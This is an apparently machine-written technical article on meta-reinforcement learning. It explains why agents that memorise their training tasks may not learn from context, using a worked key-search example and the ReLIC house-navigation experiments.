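# Why reinforcement-learning agents that can memorise their training tasks may not learn in context

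## In-context learning and in-weights learning in trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, with rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one attempt, from a reset to success or a time limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Most formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor just below 1, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

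Training of this kind tends to produce specialists. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots and spices are kept. Training the robot from scratch in each home would take too long and could be dangerous, because an untrained robot acts more or less at random. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains it on many kitchens, so that it can adapt to a new one within a few attempts.

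A task here means one fixed environment and goal structure, such as one kitchen with one arrangement of its contents. A trial is a run of several episodes in the same task, and the agent keeps its history from one episode to the next. Usage varies, and some papers call the whole run an episode. The agent's context is the history of observations, actions and rewards that its policy receives as input.

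Let $p(M)$ be a distribution over tasks, $\theta$ the weights, and $G_k$ the return of the $k$-th of the $n$ episodes in a trial. Training then looks for weights that maximise the expected return over whole trials:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_k \,\Big|\, M,\theta\right]\right]$$

Because the sum runs over the trial, a first episode spent opening cupboards can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act in games and web shops, and set how much later reward counted by multiplying the return of each later episode by a further factor, 0.6 by default. At a factor of zero, the agent would get no credit in the first episode for discovering something that helps in the second. The outer expectation is over tasks, but training uses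 only a sample of them, and as Beck and colleagues point out, the tasks an agent meets afterwards may not match that sample.

### RL² and the two speeds of learning

Two groups arrived at the same basic method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), at Berkeley and OpenAI, described it in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), mostly at DeepMind, described it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next.

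In RL², each trial begins with a randomly chosen task and an empty hidden state. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then updates the hidden state and picks an action. The environment resets when an episode ends, but the hidden state carries over until the end of the trial, when the program clears it and draws another task. After each batch of trials, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per trial.

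This procedure does not specify how the network should learn or which task it is in. Duan and colleagues argued that the network has to work out both from its history if different tasks require different strategies.

The agent learns in two ways. Slow learning changes the weights over thousands of trials and stops when training stops. Fast learning happens in the hidden state within a single trial, while the weights stay fixed. A standard algorithm for slow learning can produce a fast learning process that works quite differently.

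The simplest test bed is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. Given five arms and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 6.7 units of reward on average, against 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy that is provably optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network closed that gap when they trained it to imitate the Gittins strategy, so it had the capacity to do better, but the slow algorithm had failed to find the right weights.

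Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, froze its weights, and tested it on 300 new bandits. The network beat two standard hand-designed strategies but not the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance.

Another of their bandits shows that the fast process can include deliberate exploration. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls per trial. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, with a different good arm each trial. The eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm was the good one. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm for the remaining four pulls, for an average total reward of 20.55. Trying the ten arms one by one, and staying with the good one once found, gives an average of 11.

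Later work mostly replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A recurrent network must compress everything it may need into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer takes the history itself as input, often several episodes of it, and uses attention to pick out the earlier steps relevant to the present one. This requires more computation as the history grows. As with recurrent networks, the weights change slowly during training, and afterwards the agent makes fast use of the history.

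### What in-context learning looks like

In-context learning is improvement within a trial that comes from the context while the weights stay fixed. Researchers usually test for it by letting the trained agent play several episodes of a task held out of training and plotting its performance against the episode number.

Duan and colleagues did this with mazes that the agent saw from the inside. It trained on 1,000 combinations of maze layout and target position, with two episodes in each, and they tested it on 1,000 others. They also let it run for five episodes, and tried larger mazes than any in training. Their best training run gave these results:

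| Episode | Small mazes: steps to target | Small mazes: success | Large mazes: steps to target | Large mazes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The drop from 52.4 steps to 39.1 is in-context learning. The mazes were new and the weights did not change, so the agent must have carried something over from the first episode. The success rate hardly changes because the agent nearly always finds the target anyway, so it can only improve by finding it sooner. The improvement does not continue past the second episode, the last in each training trial. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

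The curve can be much steeper. Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow had run on monkeys in the 1940s. In each trial, the network saw two photographs and chose one by turning towards it. One photograph, picked arbitrarily at the start of the trial, always carried the reward. The pair stayed the same for up to ten choices, but the photographs swapped sides at random. All the photographs used in testing were new. In successful training runs, the network guessed on the first choice and then picked the rewarded photograph every time. With the better of two architectures, 43% of runs reached this level.

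Wang and colleagues also reinterpreted a maze experiment by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues in which the layout was always the same and the goal moved between trials. The agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, did not get faster on later visits.

An agent can also do well in its first episode and then fail to improve. Suppose it finds the object in 60% of unfamiliar houses on its first attempt, and still in 60% on its twentieth attempt in the same house. It has a general skill at searching houses that carries over to new ones, but it has learned nothing about the house it is in. Some agents built to adapt show flat curves like this. *METTA* (2026) compares the paths of three such agents in episodes 1, 2, 5 and 10 of maze trials with very sparse rewards. Two older designs tended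 to repeat much the same exploration throughout the trial, both halfway through training and at the end. The new design, which has an added memory, explored broadly at first and then headed more directly for the goal.

Some published curves rise simply because the agent gets more attempts. Jiang and colleagues report the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, which cannot fall as attempts are added. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, will have solved 66% of tasks after three attempts without learning anything. One of their baselines, trained on single episodes in the ordinary way, climbs from 12.5% to 16.8% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for this reason. Evidence of in-context learning has to come from the success rate in each episode taken separately, or from a gain larger than repeated attempts alone would give.

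### Knowledge in the weights

In-weights learning stores knowledge in the network's parameters during training, and the network then uses it without help from the context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, 2022) compared this with in-context learning and found that the training data influenced which one a transformer acquired. With some data, a single network acquired both.

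Every capable agent relies on in-weights learning to some degree. The robot cook, for example, should not have to discover in each new kitchen that doors open. Memorisation is the narrower case in which the agent solves its training tasks from stored answers that do not carry over to new tasks. A robot that has stored where the salt is in each of its training kitchens has memorised those kitchens.

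Task identification lies between memorisation and learning something new. The agent uses the context only to work out which training task it is in, and then applies the stored answer. In the maze experiment, it would look around until it recognised one of the 1,000 training layouts and then walk the route it had stored. On training tasks this produces a rising curve, just as learning the maze from scratch would. In a new maze the two give different results, because task identification can at best supply the route for the most similar-looking training maze. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions task identification as one hypothesis for why the early agents did well only on tasks close to those they had trained on.

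### The field in 2025 and 2026

According to a survey by Moeini and colleagues, the term "in-context reinforcement learning" dates only from work by Michael Laskin and colleagues, who trained a transformer to imitate the recorded learning histories of other agents. The survey divides the field by training method. One branch imitates recorded behaviour. The other follows RL² and trains on reward alone, so any learning procedure inside the network has to emerge during training. The newer agents in this second branch can handle tasks further from their training than the early ones could, and Moeini and colleagues call the reason an open problem. All the demonstrations in the survey, which concentrates on work since Laskin's, ran in simulation.

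Researchers have begun to explain theoretically why reward training produces this ability. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, studies a transformer that learns to predict how much reward a policy will earn. It proves that at least one of the weight settings that minimise the training loss makes the network learn from its context. The proof does not rule out other settings that minimise the loss without making the network learn this way.

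In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the open language model Qwen3-14B on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. Each trial had three episodes, the full transcript stayed in the context, and the reward was the number of episodes won. On two games it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and far outperformed the same kind of model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also criticised a concurrent study for testing its agent in its training environments, where it is hard to distinguish adaptation from memorisation.

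By July 2026, discussion had moved to environments that change while the agent is in them. Run and Ding (2026) survey that work in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They start from a strict definition, under which a model with fixed parameters must use its interaction history to infer the task's structure and choose better actions. They note that a transformer can train on trajectories and pass a test on held-out tasks without meeting this definition. Their deciding test is to give the policy the same observation with a different valid context and see whether its actions change in the direction the context implies.

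These definitions help us recognise in-context learning, but they don't explain when training will produce it. In an experiment with a simulated robot that searches houses for small objects, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) reported in *ReLIC* that in-context learning emerged only when the training data was too diverse for the model to overfit. They suggested that a model that can overfit has no incentive to use its context. They discussed this in a few sentences on the limits of their method. Wider evidence is needed to judge how far it holds for other agents and what kind of diversity is required.

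## A worked example: why remembered tasks remove the reason to use context

A problem small enough to solve by hand can quantify Elawady and colleagues' claim about incentives. A house has ten rooms, one of which contains a key. In each episode, the agent starts at the front door and opens rooms until it finds the key. A trial has five episodes. The key stays in the same room throughout the trial, but the doors close between episodes. The agent's reward for a trial is minus the number of rooms it opens. No policy can open fewer than five rooms in a trial.

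The agent can see which doors it has already opened in an episode, so it never tries a room twice. If the key is equally likely to be in any of the ten rooms, the agent opens (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 rooms on average, whatever order it searches them in.

### What each policy pays

An agent trains on a fixed set of houses that it can tell apart by sight. Each house always has its key in the same room, and after enough visits the agent's weights encode which room that is for every house. This memoriser opens one room per episode, for a total penalty of 5 per trial.

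If the houses instead look alike, and the key is equally likely to be in room 2, 3, 7 or 9, the agent cannot know at the front door which of the four tasks it is in, but it learns to try only those rooms. This is task identification, and a policy that does it is an identifier. The agent opens 2.5 rooms on average in the first episode and goes straight to the right one in each of the other four, so it opens 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 rooms in total.

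In the final case, the key is placed in a new random room at the start of every trial. The learner, a policy that uses its context, searches once and then returns to the room where it found the key, making 5.5 + 4 = 9.5 room visits on average. A policy that ignores earlier episodes searches from scratch each time and averages 5 × 5.5 = 27.5 visits.

| Policy | Training houses | First episode | Other four episodes | Whole trial | In a new house |
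|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | Recognisable, key never moves | 1 | 4 | 5 | about 27.5 |
| Identifier | Look alike, four known key positions | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | finds the key 40% of the time |
| Learner | Fresh random position each trial | 5.5 | 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Searcher without context | Fresh random position each trial | 5.5 | 22 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

One formula covers all of these. Let $k$ be the number of rooms where the key could be, given what the agent sees at the front door and what its weights hold. Over $n$ episodes, a policy that ignores earlier episodes pays $n(k+1)/2$, and a policy that uses them pays $(k+1)/2 + (n-1)$. The difference is what context is worth:

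$$\frac{(n-1)(k-1)}{2}$$

With five episodes, that comes to 18 rooms when the key could be anywhere ($k=10$), 6 rooms for the identifier ($k=4$) and nothing for the memoriser ($k=1$). The identifier has a reason to use its context, but only to choose among four rooms, and nothing rewards it for learning to search the other six. In a problem this small, the learner is in effect an identifier with a complete list. A real house has too many possible arrangements to list, so a policy needs a general method of finding things out.

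Trained agents can discover the learner's strategy. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) hid a goal in a small grid and gave the agent six episodes of 15 steps. The best possible strategy sweeps the candidate squares, and from the second episode onwards it does as well as an agent that knew the goal in advance. Their trained agent reached that level by the third episode. *ContraBAR* (2023) reports that its agent similarly swept the possible goals and then returned directly to the correct one, both on a grid and on a semicircle.

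### The same policies in a new house

In a house not used in training, with the key equally likely to be in any room, the learner opens an average of 9.5 rooms in total, as before. The memoriser has no stored room for this house. If it falls back on searching, it opens an average of 5.5 rooms in the first episode. In training it never needed to look up where it last found a key, so it opens another 5.5 in each later episode, or about 27.5 in all. An identifier that checks only its four known rooms finds the key in 40% of these houses. In the other 60%, it opens four rooms per episode and never finds the key.

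The figure for the memoriser assumes that it still searches sensibly, and it may not. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. It could keep guessing until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures it either got the label at once or repeated the same wrong guess for the rest of the episode. They compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first failure and one that worked by elimination. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures. In nine out of ten new houses, a memoriser with the same fault would keep going back to the same wrong room forever.

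### How much context is worth

Training sets are rarely all remembered or all new. Let $f$ be the fraction of training houses that the agent recognises and whose key position its weights hold. In those houses it pays 5 with or without context. In the rest it pays 9.5 with context and 27.5 without. The average saving per trial is therefore

$$\left[5f + 27.5(1-f)\right] - \left[5f + 9.5(1-f)\right] = 18(1-f)$$

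Using context saves 18 rooms when the agent remembers none of the houses, 1.8 when it remembers 90% of them, and 0.18 when it remembers 99%. Longer trials increase the saving, but it still shrinks by the same proportion as the agent remembers more houses. With 50 episodes instead of five, it falls from 220.5 rooms at $f=0$ to about 2.2 at $f=0.99$.

An algorithm that could compute the saving of 0.18 rooms exactly would eventually learn to use context. Reinforcement learning has to estimate the saving from batches of trials in which the number of rooms searched also varies for other reasons. For example, a searcher without context may search anywhere from 5 to 50 rooms in a trial, depending on where the key is. Trials in remembered houses provide no information about the value of context, because the agent searches 5 rooms with or without it. At $f=0.99$, a batch of 100 trials contains on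 average one in a house that isn't remembered, so the algorithm needs roughly 100 times as many trials as at $f=0$ to detect the benefit equally reliably. If random exploration makes the number of rooms searched vary just as much in remembered houses, the factor is closer to 10,000, because the benefit is a hundredth as large while the noise is the same.

Some training methods skip mastered tasks for a related reason. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) chose physics puzzles with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the puzzle. This value is zero for puzzles the agent always or never solves. A comparable filter in the key search would drop remembered houses from training and so lower $f$ among the rest.

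Reward also favours memory directly. In a familiar house, a policy that always searches first visits 9.5 rooms per trial and the memoriser visits 5, so storing the answer saves 4.5 rooms per trial during training. In a new house, the memoriser visits 18 more rooms than the learner. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar example of a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With a limited set of training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the unfamiliar map more than 5% of the time, which would make peeking the better choice.

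The fraction $f$ also tends to rise during training. With 1,000 fixed houses, an agent has visited each about ten times after 10,000 trials and about 1,000 times after a million. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the equivalent in classification, where a model sees some labelled examples and must label one more. Its simplified model has one predictor that stores a label for each item and another that copies labels from the context, and it uses whichever has the lower expected error on the current item. Stored labels improve each time their item appears, while copied labels are only as good as the context, which may contain irrelevant examples. So the model uses stored labels for common items and context for rare ones, and with enough further training it has seen the rare items often enough to use stored labels for them too.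 An agent trained on a fixed set of houses faces the same shift, so it has most to gain from its context early in training, when it has memorised least.

### Two conditions

Context is useful only if a task requires information that an agent has to discover through experience in that task, and the agent's weights don't already contain it. An agent new to a house with a fixed key would have to search for the key, but an agent that has memorised the houses already has the key's location in its weights.

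In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) design training for language-model agents. Their ideal training tasks require information about the environment that the agent cannot have beforehand. They warn that if the agent can earn full reward on each task from scratch, the training may degenerate into ordinary reinforcement learning on separate tasks. They also prove, for a simple two-action problem, that an unbalanced mix of tasks can teach a long-lasting preference for one action, whatever the context.

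The second condition depends on whether the answer is in the weights, and an agent can recognise a house without knowing where its key is. If an agent knows the look and floor plan of every training house, but the key moves to a random room before each trial, the agent recognises the house and still has ten rooms to consider. Context is then worth the full 18 rooms. Elawady and colleagues scattered small objects at random through their simulated houses for this reason, so that recognising a scene would not reveal where the objects were. The identifier, by contrast, cannot tell one house from another at the front door, but its weights have already ruled out six rooms. Only houses with a stored answer count towards $f$, however many others the agent recognises.

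Adding more fixed houses is a weaker remedy than moving the key. Storing which of ten rooms holds the key takes about 3.3 bits, so storing the key locations for 1,000 houses takes about 3,300 bits. Elawady and colleagues' policy network has 4.5 million parameters. A network also needs capacity to tell the houses apart by sight, but storage alone is unlikely to stop it from memorising a few thousand of them.

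In some domains, designers have less freedom to change the right answer from task to task. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call tasks mutually exclusive when no single model can solve them all without looking at the examples for each task. Identical-looking houses with keys in different rooms are mutually exclusive. In image classification, designers can get the same effect by shuffling which label goes with which class. They cannot do this for a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the patient's medical history is the context, because a drug has to suit the symptoms. Such a system can memorise its training patients and ignore their histories. Yin and colleagues argue that it would then do no better on new patients than an ordinary model trained on everyone's pooled data.

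Diversity alone does not meet the condition of hidden information. If there were ten million different houses, each with a note on the front door naming the room where the key is, an agent could not memorise them all, but it would not need to because it could learn to read the note. It would then incur a penalty of 5 per trial in every house, whether or not it had seen the house before, and have no use for its context.

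*Kinetix* comes close to this. Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent controls whatever motors and thrusters the scene contains, and it sees the position, speed and other properties of every object. Matthews and colleagues note that the policy does not need a memory because nothing is hidden. After training on random puzzles, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed puzzles and some of the medium-sized ones, without having trained on them and without any adaptation. Progress on the large puzzles was slow and uneven. On those, an agent could in principle benefit from remembering which attempts had failed, because it had not yet learned the general rule well. Ghosh and colleagues make this point for reinforcement learning in general,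 noting that an agent that has learned the rule from limited data can still be uncertain about a task even when it can observe everything.

Randomness added during training therefore has to make the answer less predictable. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) distinguishes randomness that does this from randomness that doesn't, in classification and regression. Rotating an image varies the input, but the image still predicts its label as well as before. Randomly changing the labels, in the same way throughout a task, makes the answer harder to predict from the input alone, so the model has to work out the change from the task's examples. If every house keeps its key in the kitchen, repainting the walls is like rotating the image, while moving the key from room to room between trials is like changing the labels.

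### Can a policy remember and adapt?

A network could do both, going straight to the key in familiar houses and learning from experience in the others. Whenever $f$ is below 1, this combination earns the highest reward. At $f=0.99$ it visits an average of 5.045 rooms per trial, compared with 5.225 for a memoriser that searches unfamiliar houses without context. When the agent remembers every training house, the two policies tie at 5. Training for reward then favours neither acquiring the ability to adapt nor keeping it. Whether the network keeps this ability depends on other things, such as how the network started out and which strategy it learned first.

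In experiments with transformers trained on classification, in-context learning sometimes persisted and sometimes faded. Chan and colleagues found cases where in-context and in-weights learning persisted together when either could solve the task equally well. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), in-context learning appeared and was then slowly replaced by in-weights learning, even though the context always contained a usable example. The training loss kept falling as this happened. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persisted when the examples in the context matched the item in the query. None of these models was a reinforcement-learning agent, so the results show what can happen to an unrewarded ability, but not how often it happens in agents.

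In many tasks, agents face a further difficulty because gathering information is a separate activity, which increases reward only if the agent already knows how to use the result. In the key search, the agent gets the information without any separate effort, since it has to find the key in the first episode anyway. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a robot chef that gains nothing by looking for ingredients until it can cook with them, and cannot learn to cook until it has found them.

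They tested this on a grid with four coloured buses whose destinations changed from trial to trial, so agents could not memorise the destinations in their weights. In one version, a map revealed the destinations. Agents had one episode to explore and another to reach a goal quickly. Two agents trained on final reward alone, in the manner of RL², still never learned to try the buses or read the map. They walked to the goal and earned no more than an agent that never explores.

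Liu and colleagues' own method succeeded by using memorisation. During training they gave each task an identity number, so that one part of the agent could store what to do in each task without exploring. They rewarded a separate exploring part for collecting experience that revealed the information the first part had drawn from the number. At test time the agent had no useful number, so it had to get that information by exploring. It learned to read the map in the first episode and take the right bus in the second. In a similar cooking task, it also reached the best possible return on problems outside its training set. Because the exploring part had its own reward, the agent could store the answers to its training tasks and still learn how to investigate a new one.

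## House navigation: ReLIC and random object placement

The remark about incentives comes from work by Elawady and colleagues on Extended Object Navigation (ExtObjNav), a search problem much like the hunt for the key but set in furnished three-dimensional houses. A simulated robot starts at a random spot in a house and receives the name of a type of object, such as a banana or a box of crackers. It succeeds if, within 500 steps, it stops within two metres of any object of that type with at least ten pixels of the object in view.

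The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left, turn right or stop. *Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) trains another agent on the same task and lists its policy's inputs at each step: a colour image from a camera on the robot's head, the robot's relative position, its previous action, and the type of object to look for. The reward is not on the list, so this agent has to learn about a house from what it has seen there.

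When an episode ends, the robot moves to another random spot and gets another randomly chosen target, while the objects stay where they are. A training trial lasts 4,096 steps, long enough for at least eight episodes. In the key search, finding the key once was enough to solve every later episode, but here the agent can't infer where the bowls are from where it found a banana. To do better later in the trial, it has to remember the layout of the house and the objects it passed while looking for something else.

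During training, the agent earns 2 points for a success and loses 0.001 points per step. It also earns reward as it shortens its walking distance to the nearest target, even if it cannot yet see that target.

### Filling the houses

Elawady and colleagues used 37 houses for training and 12 for validation, all from the scenes prepared for *HomeRobot* (2023), a benchmark in which robots move household objects. Human designers laid out the houses and filled them with furniture and clutter. The houses contain 21 categories of receptacle, which are surfaces, such as tables and shelves, that can hold an object.

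A program creates each arrangement by drawing 30 to 40 objects from 20 types, including bowls, apples, strawberries and tuna cans, and putting each one on a random receptacle. It then places the robot in front of each object and removes the object if the robot could not succeed from there. Elawady and colleagues report an average of 22 objects per arrangement, so a type may appear once, several times or not at all. The arrangement stays the same for the whole trial.

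Object-navigation benchmarks more often use furniture and fixtures, such as beds and toilets, which are poor targets for studying in-context learning. A designer can't easily move a bathroom between trials, so the toilet stays in the same place in each training house, and an agent that recognises the house can memorise where it is. Beds are also nearly always in bedrooms, so the knowledge in the agent's weights is nearly enough to find one even in a new house. Small objects such as tuna cans avoid both problems because they fit on any surface and a program can move them before every trial.

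Putting objects on random receptacles also means that they aren't where people would usually keep them. *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark for tidying simulated homes, tests common sense about where things belong. That knowledge doesn't help in ExtObjNav, where a bowl may well be in a bedroom. A robot in a real home would start with more knowledge of where things are than ReLIC does, and would gain less from its own experience in that home.

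The walls, furniture and receptacles never move, though, and the 20 types of object are the same in every house. In a billion steps of training, the agent visits each of the 37 houses about 6,600 times, which is more than enough to memorise the floor plans. Training therefore rewards the agent for finding out where the objects are, but hardly at all for finding out how the house is laid out, and in a new house it has to do both.

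### Results in unseen houses

ReLIC is a small, four-layer transformer that can attend to everything in its trial so far. After 500 million steps of training, Elawady and colleagues tested it in the 12 houses it had never seen. It found its target 23% of the time in the first episode and 43% of the time after 15 episodes in the same house. Both figures are success rates for a single episode, not for repeated attempts combined.

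They also measured how direct the robot's routes were, using a standard score called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i,\,L_i^*)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L_i$ is the length of the robot's path, and $L_i^*$ is the length of the shortest possible path. ReLIC's score rose from 0.07 to 0.188 over the trial, partly because its success rate rose. Dividing each score by the matching success rate gives the average directness of the successful episodes, which also rose, from about 0.30 to 0.44.

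None of the four comparison agents improved during the trial. Two were transformers that could only attend to the current episode, so they could not learn from earlier ones. They found the target about 20% of the time throughout, which is roughly the success rate that general skill at searching houses gives here. The other two, RL² and Transformer-XL, could carry information between episodes. RL² used a recurrent network, and Transformer-XL, an older design, used a rolling memory that covered about 1,024 steps. Both began at around 10% and showed no in-context learning, and RL² got worse as the trial went on.

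Further tests indicate that ReLIC's improvement depends on what it remembers about the objects. When Elawady and colleagues asked for the same type of object 19 times in a row, ReLIC's success rate rose for every type. It also did well on types it had not yet had to look for if they came up late in the trial, when it had usually had a chance to see them while looking for something else. They also examined the network's attention after 2,455 steps in an unfamiliar house. When they named a target, some parts of the network attended to the earlier moments when that type of object had been in view.

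The most informative of these tests replaced the agent's own history with recordings of a guide program walking the shortest path to various objects in an unseen house. The guide succeeded only about 80% of the time, because something often blocked its view of the object. Although ReLIC had never trained on demonstrations, it succeeded about 5% more often with 16 of them in its context than after 16 episodes of its own. The house, the weights and the kind of target were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the content of the context, which an agent reciting stored answers would not have used.

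Longer training and longer trials raised success rates further. A version trained for a billion steps, still in trials of 4,096 steps, exceeded 50% success after 20 episodes and 55% after 80. Another version, trained with 64,000 steps of context, kept improving over 175 episodes.

These scores are no longer the best that robots achieve in simulated houses. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a store of maps, task records and notes about each house, without training it in navigation. On GOAT-Bench, a different benchmark with a series of targets in each house, it completed 83.7% of the searches, 18.6 points more than in separate sessions that had only their own context. People designed that memory and the procedure for consulting it, whereas ReLIC had to learn from reward to consult its history, so ReLIC is the better case for studying the incentive to do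 so.

### Other ways to get a flat curve

An agent that has memorised its training houses would not improve in new ones, but neither would an agent with any of several other faults. Elawady and colleagues demonstrate a number of these faults. They ran most of the relevant comparisons in ReplicaCAD, a set of smaller scenes where success rates are higher overall.

Too little training can produce a flat success curve. ReLIC's success rate stayed constant across the episodes of a trial after 52 million steps of training, and still did after 157 million. The ability to learn in context appeared later. Between 262 and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by only 2 points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. The training houses were the same throughout, so a researcher who had stopped at 157 million steps might have wrongly blamed the data for the flat curve.

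ReLIC began to use context late in training, which is hard to explain with a simple account based on incentives, because context is most useful early, when the weights store the fewest answers. This is probably because an agent has to be able to steer through doorways and recognise a bowl before remembering the bowl's position can help it get any reward. Liu and colleagues' robot chef faces a similar problem.

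When the weights are updated also makes a large difference. ReLIC trains with PPO, a standard algorithm that alternates between collecting new experience and using it to adjust the weights. Because the trials are so long, updating only at the end of each one would make updates rare. ReLIC therefore makes a partial update every 256 steps during the trial, 15 in all, and a full update at the end. After each update, the program recomputes the network's internal record of the earlier steps, because the old weights produced it. Without partial updates, success in the first episode was 40% lower, and it rose by only 5 points over the trial instead of 25.

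Another ingredient, Sink-KV, fixes a problem with attention. In an ordinary transformer, each attention head (a unit that looks up earlier steps) spreads a total weight of exactly 1 over the history. It has to attend to something, even when the robot has just arrived and has seen only a blank wall. Sink-KV gives each head an extra entry to attend to. In the version in ReLIC's main runs, that entry contributes nothing to the output, so the weight on step $i$ becomes

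$$w_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

where $x_i$ is the relevance score of step $i$ and $s$ is the score of the extra entry. When $s$ is much larger than the other scores, the head is in effect switched off. Elawady and colleagues found one head that stayed off during the first episode of a trial and turned to the history in later ones. With Sink-KV, the agent reached 90% success after 200 million steps. Without any such device, it was still below 40%.

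Partial updates mattered in ExtObjNav and in a grid task with 100 steps per episode, but not in a visual task with 50 steps. Sink-KV mattered in the two tasks with camera images but not in the grid task. Whether a given fault flattens the curve therefore depends on the task as well as the agent.

The agent's ability to detect objects also matters. The image network that ReLIC started from was weak at detecting small objects, according to Gupta and colleagues. Elawady and colleagues first trained it to detect the 20 object types, using 21,000 labelled pictures from the training houses, and then froze it. An agent that passes a strawberry without detecting it cannot later recall where it was. Strawberries and tuna cans remained hard for ReLIC to find even after repeated episodes, and poor detection may be part of the reason.

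### The evidence on diversity

None of these comparisons changes how many houses or arrangements the agent trains on. Elawady and colleagues write that they "found" diverse data to be necessary, which suggests that earlier runs on less varied data had failed, but they present no such runs. The 14 experimental set-ups listed in their published code vary the network, the update schedule, the form of Sink-KV and the context length. Some also use the smaller scenes, but none varies the number of arrangements within a set of houses.

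The closest thing to a diversity experiment concerns the order of episodes. During training, the program shuffles the earlier episodes in the agent's context after each partial update, so the network receives the same experience in many different orders. Without shuffling, final success in the smaller scenes was about 3 points lower and the agent learned somewhat less efficiently within a trial. The researchers think shuffling helps by making the contexts more diverse. It does not make the tasks more diverse, however, because the bananas stay in the same places. An agent that had memorised their arrangement could still use its stored answers.

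Showing that memorisation flattens the curve would also require results from the training houses. If each house had a single arrangement, a memoriser would find its targets there quickly from the first episode and do poorly in new houses, whereas an agent that had failed to learn would do poorly in both. ReLIC's comparison agents had flat curves in new houses, but two had no access to earlier episodes and the recurrent ones had a success rate of only 10%, so the flat curves are not evidence of memorisation.

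*Memo* comes closer to the necessary comparison. Gupta and colleagues started from ReLIC's training method and gave the agent a more compact memory. About every 256 steps, the network condenses what it has just seen into 32 summary entries. After that, it can attend to the summaries but not to the original steps. This agent succeeded 7.5% more often on average than a transformer with access to the full history, while attending to about an eighth as many entries. Both agents improved for about 10,000 steps in a new house, two and a half times the length of a training trial, and then declined.

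Gupta and colleagues plotted success in both training and validation houses to see whether their weaker variants had failed to learn or had learned something that did not carry over to new houses. They found both kinds of failure. When they stopped varying the interval between summaries, the agent did worse in its training houses than the standard agent did in new ones. Overfitting to the houses cannot explain that, since an overfitted agent does well in training.

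Changing the number of summary entries had a different effect. Agents with 16, 32 or 64 entries did equally well in the training houses for about the first 7,500 steps, after which performance declined faster with 16 or 64 entries than with 32. In new houses, the 32-entry version did best and the 64-entry version worst. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the larger summaries had overfitted to the length of the training trials. This is a failure to generalise to different lengths of time in a house, which memorising where the objects were in training would not cause.

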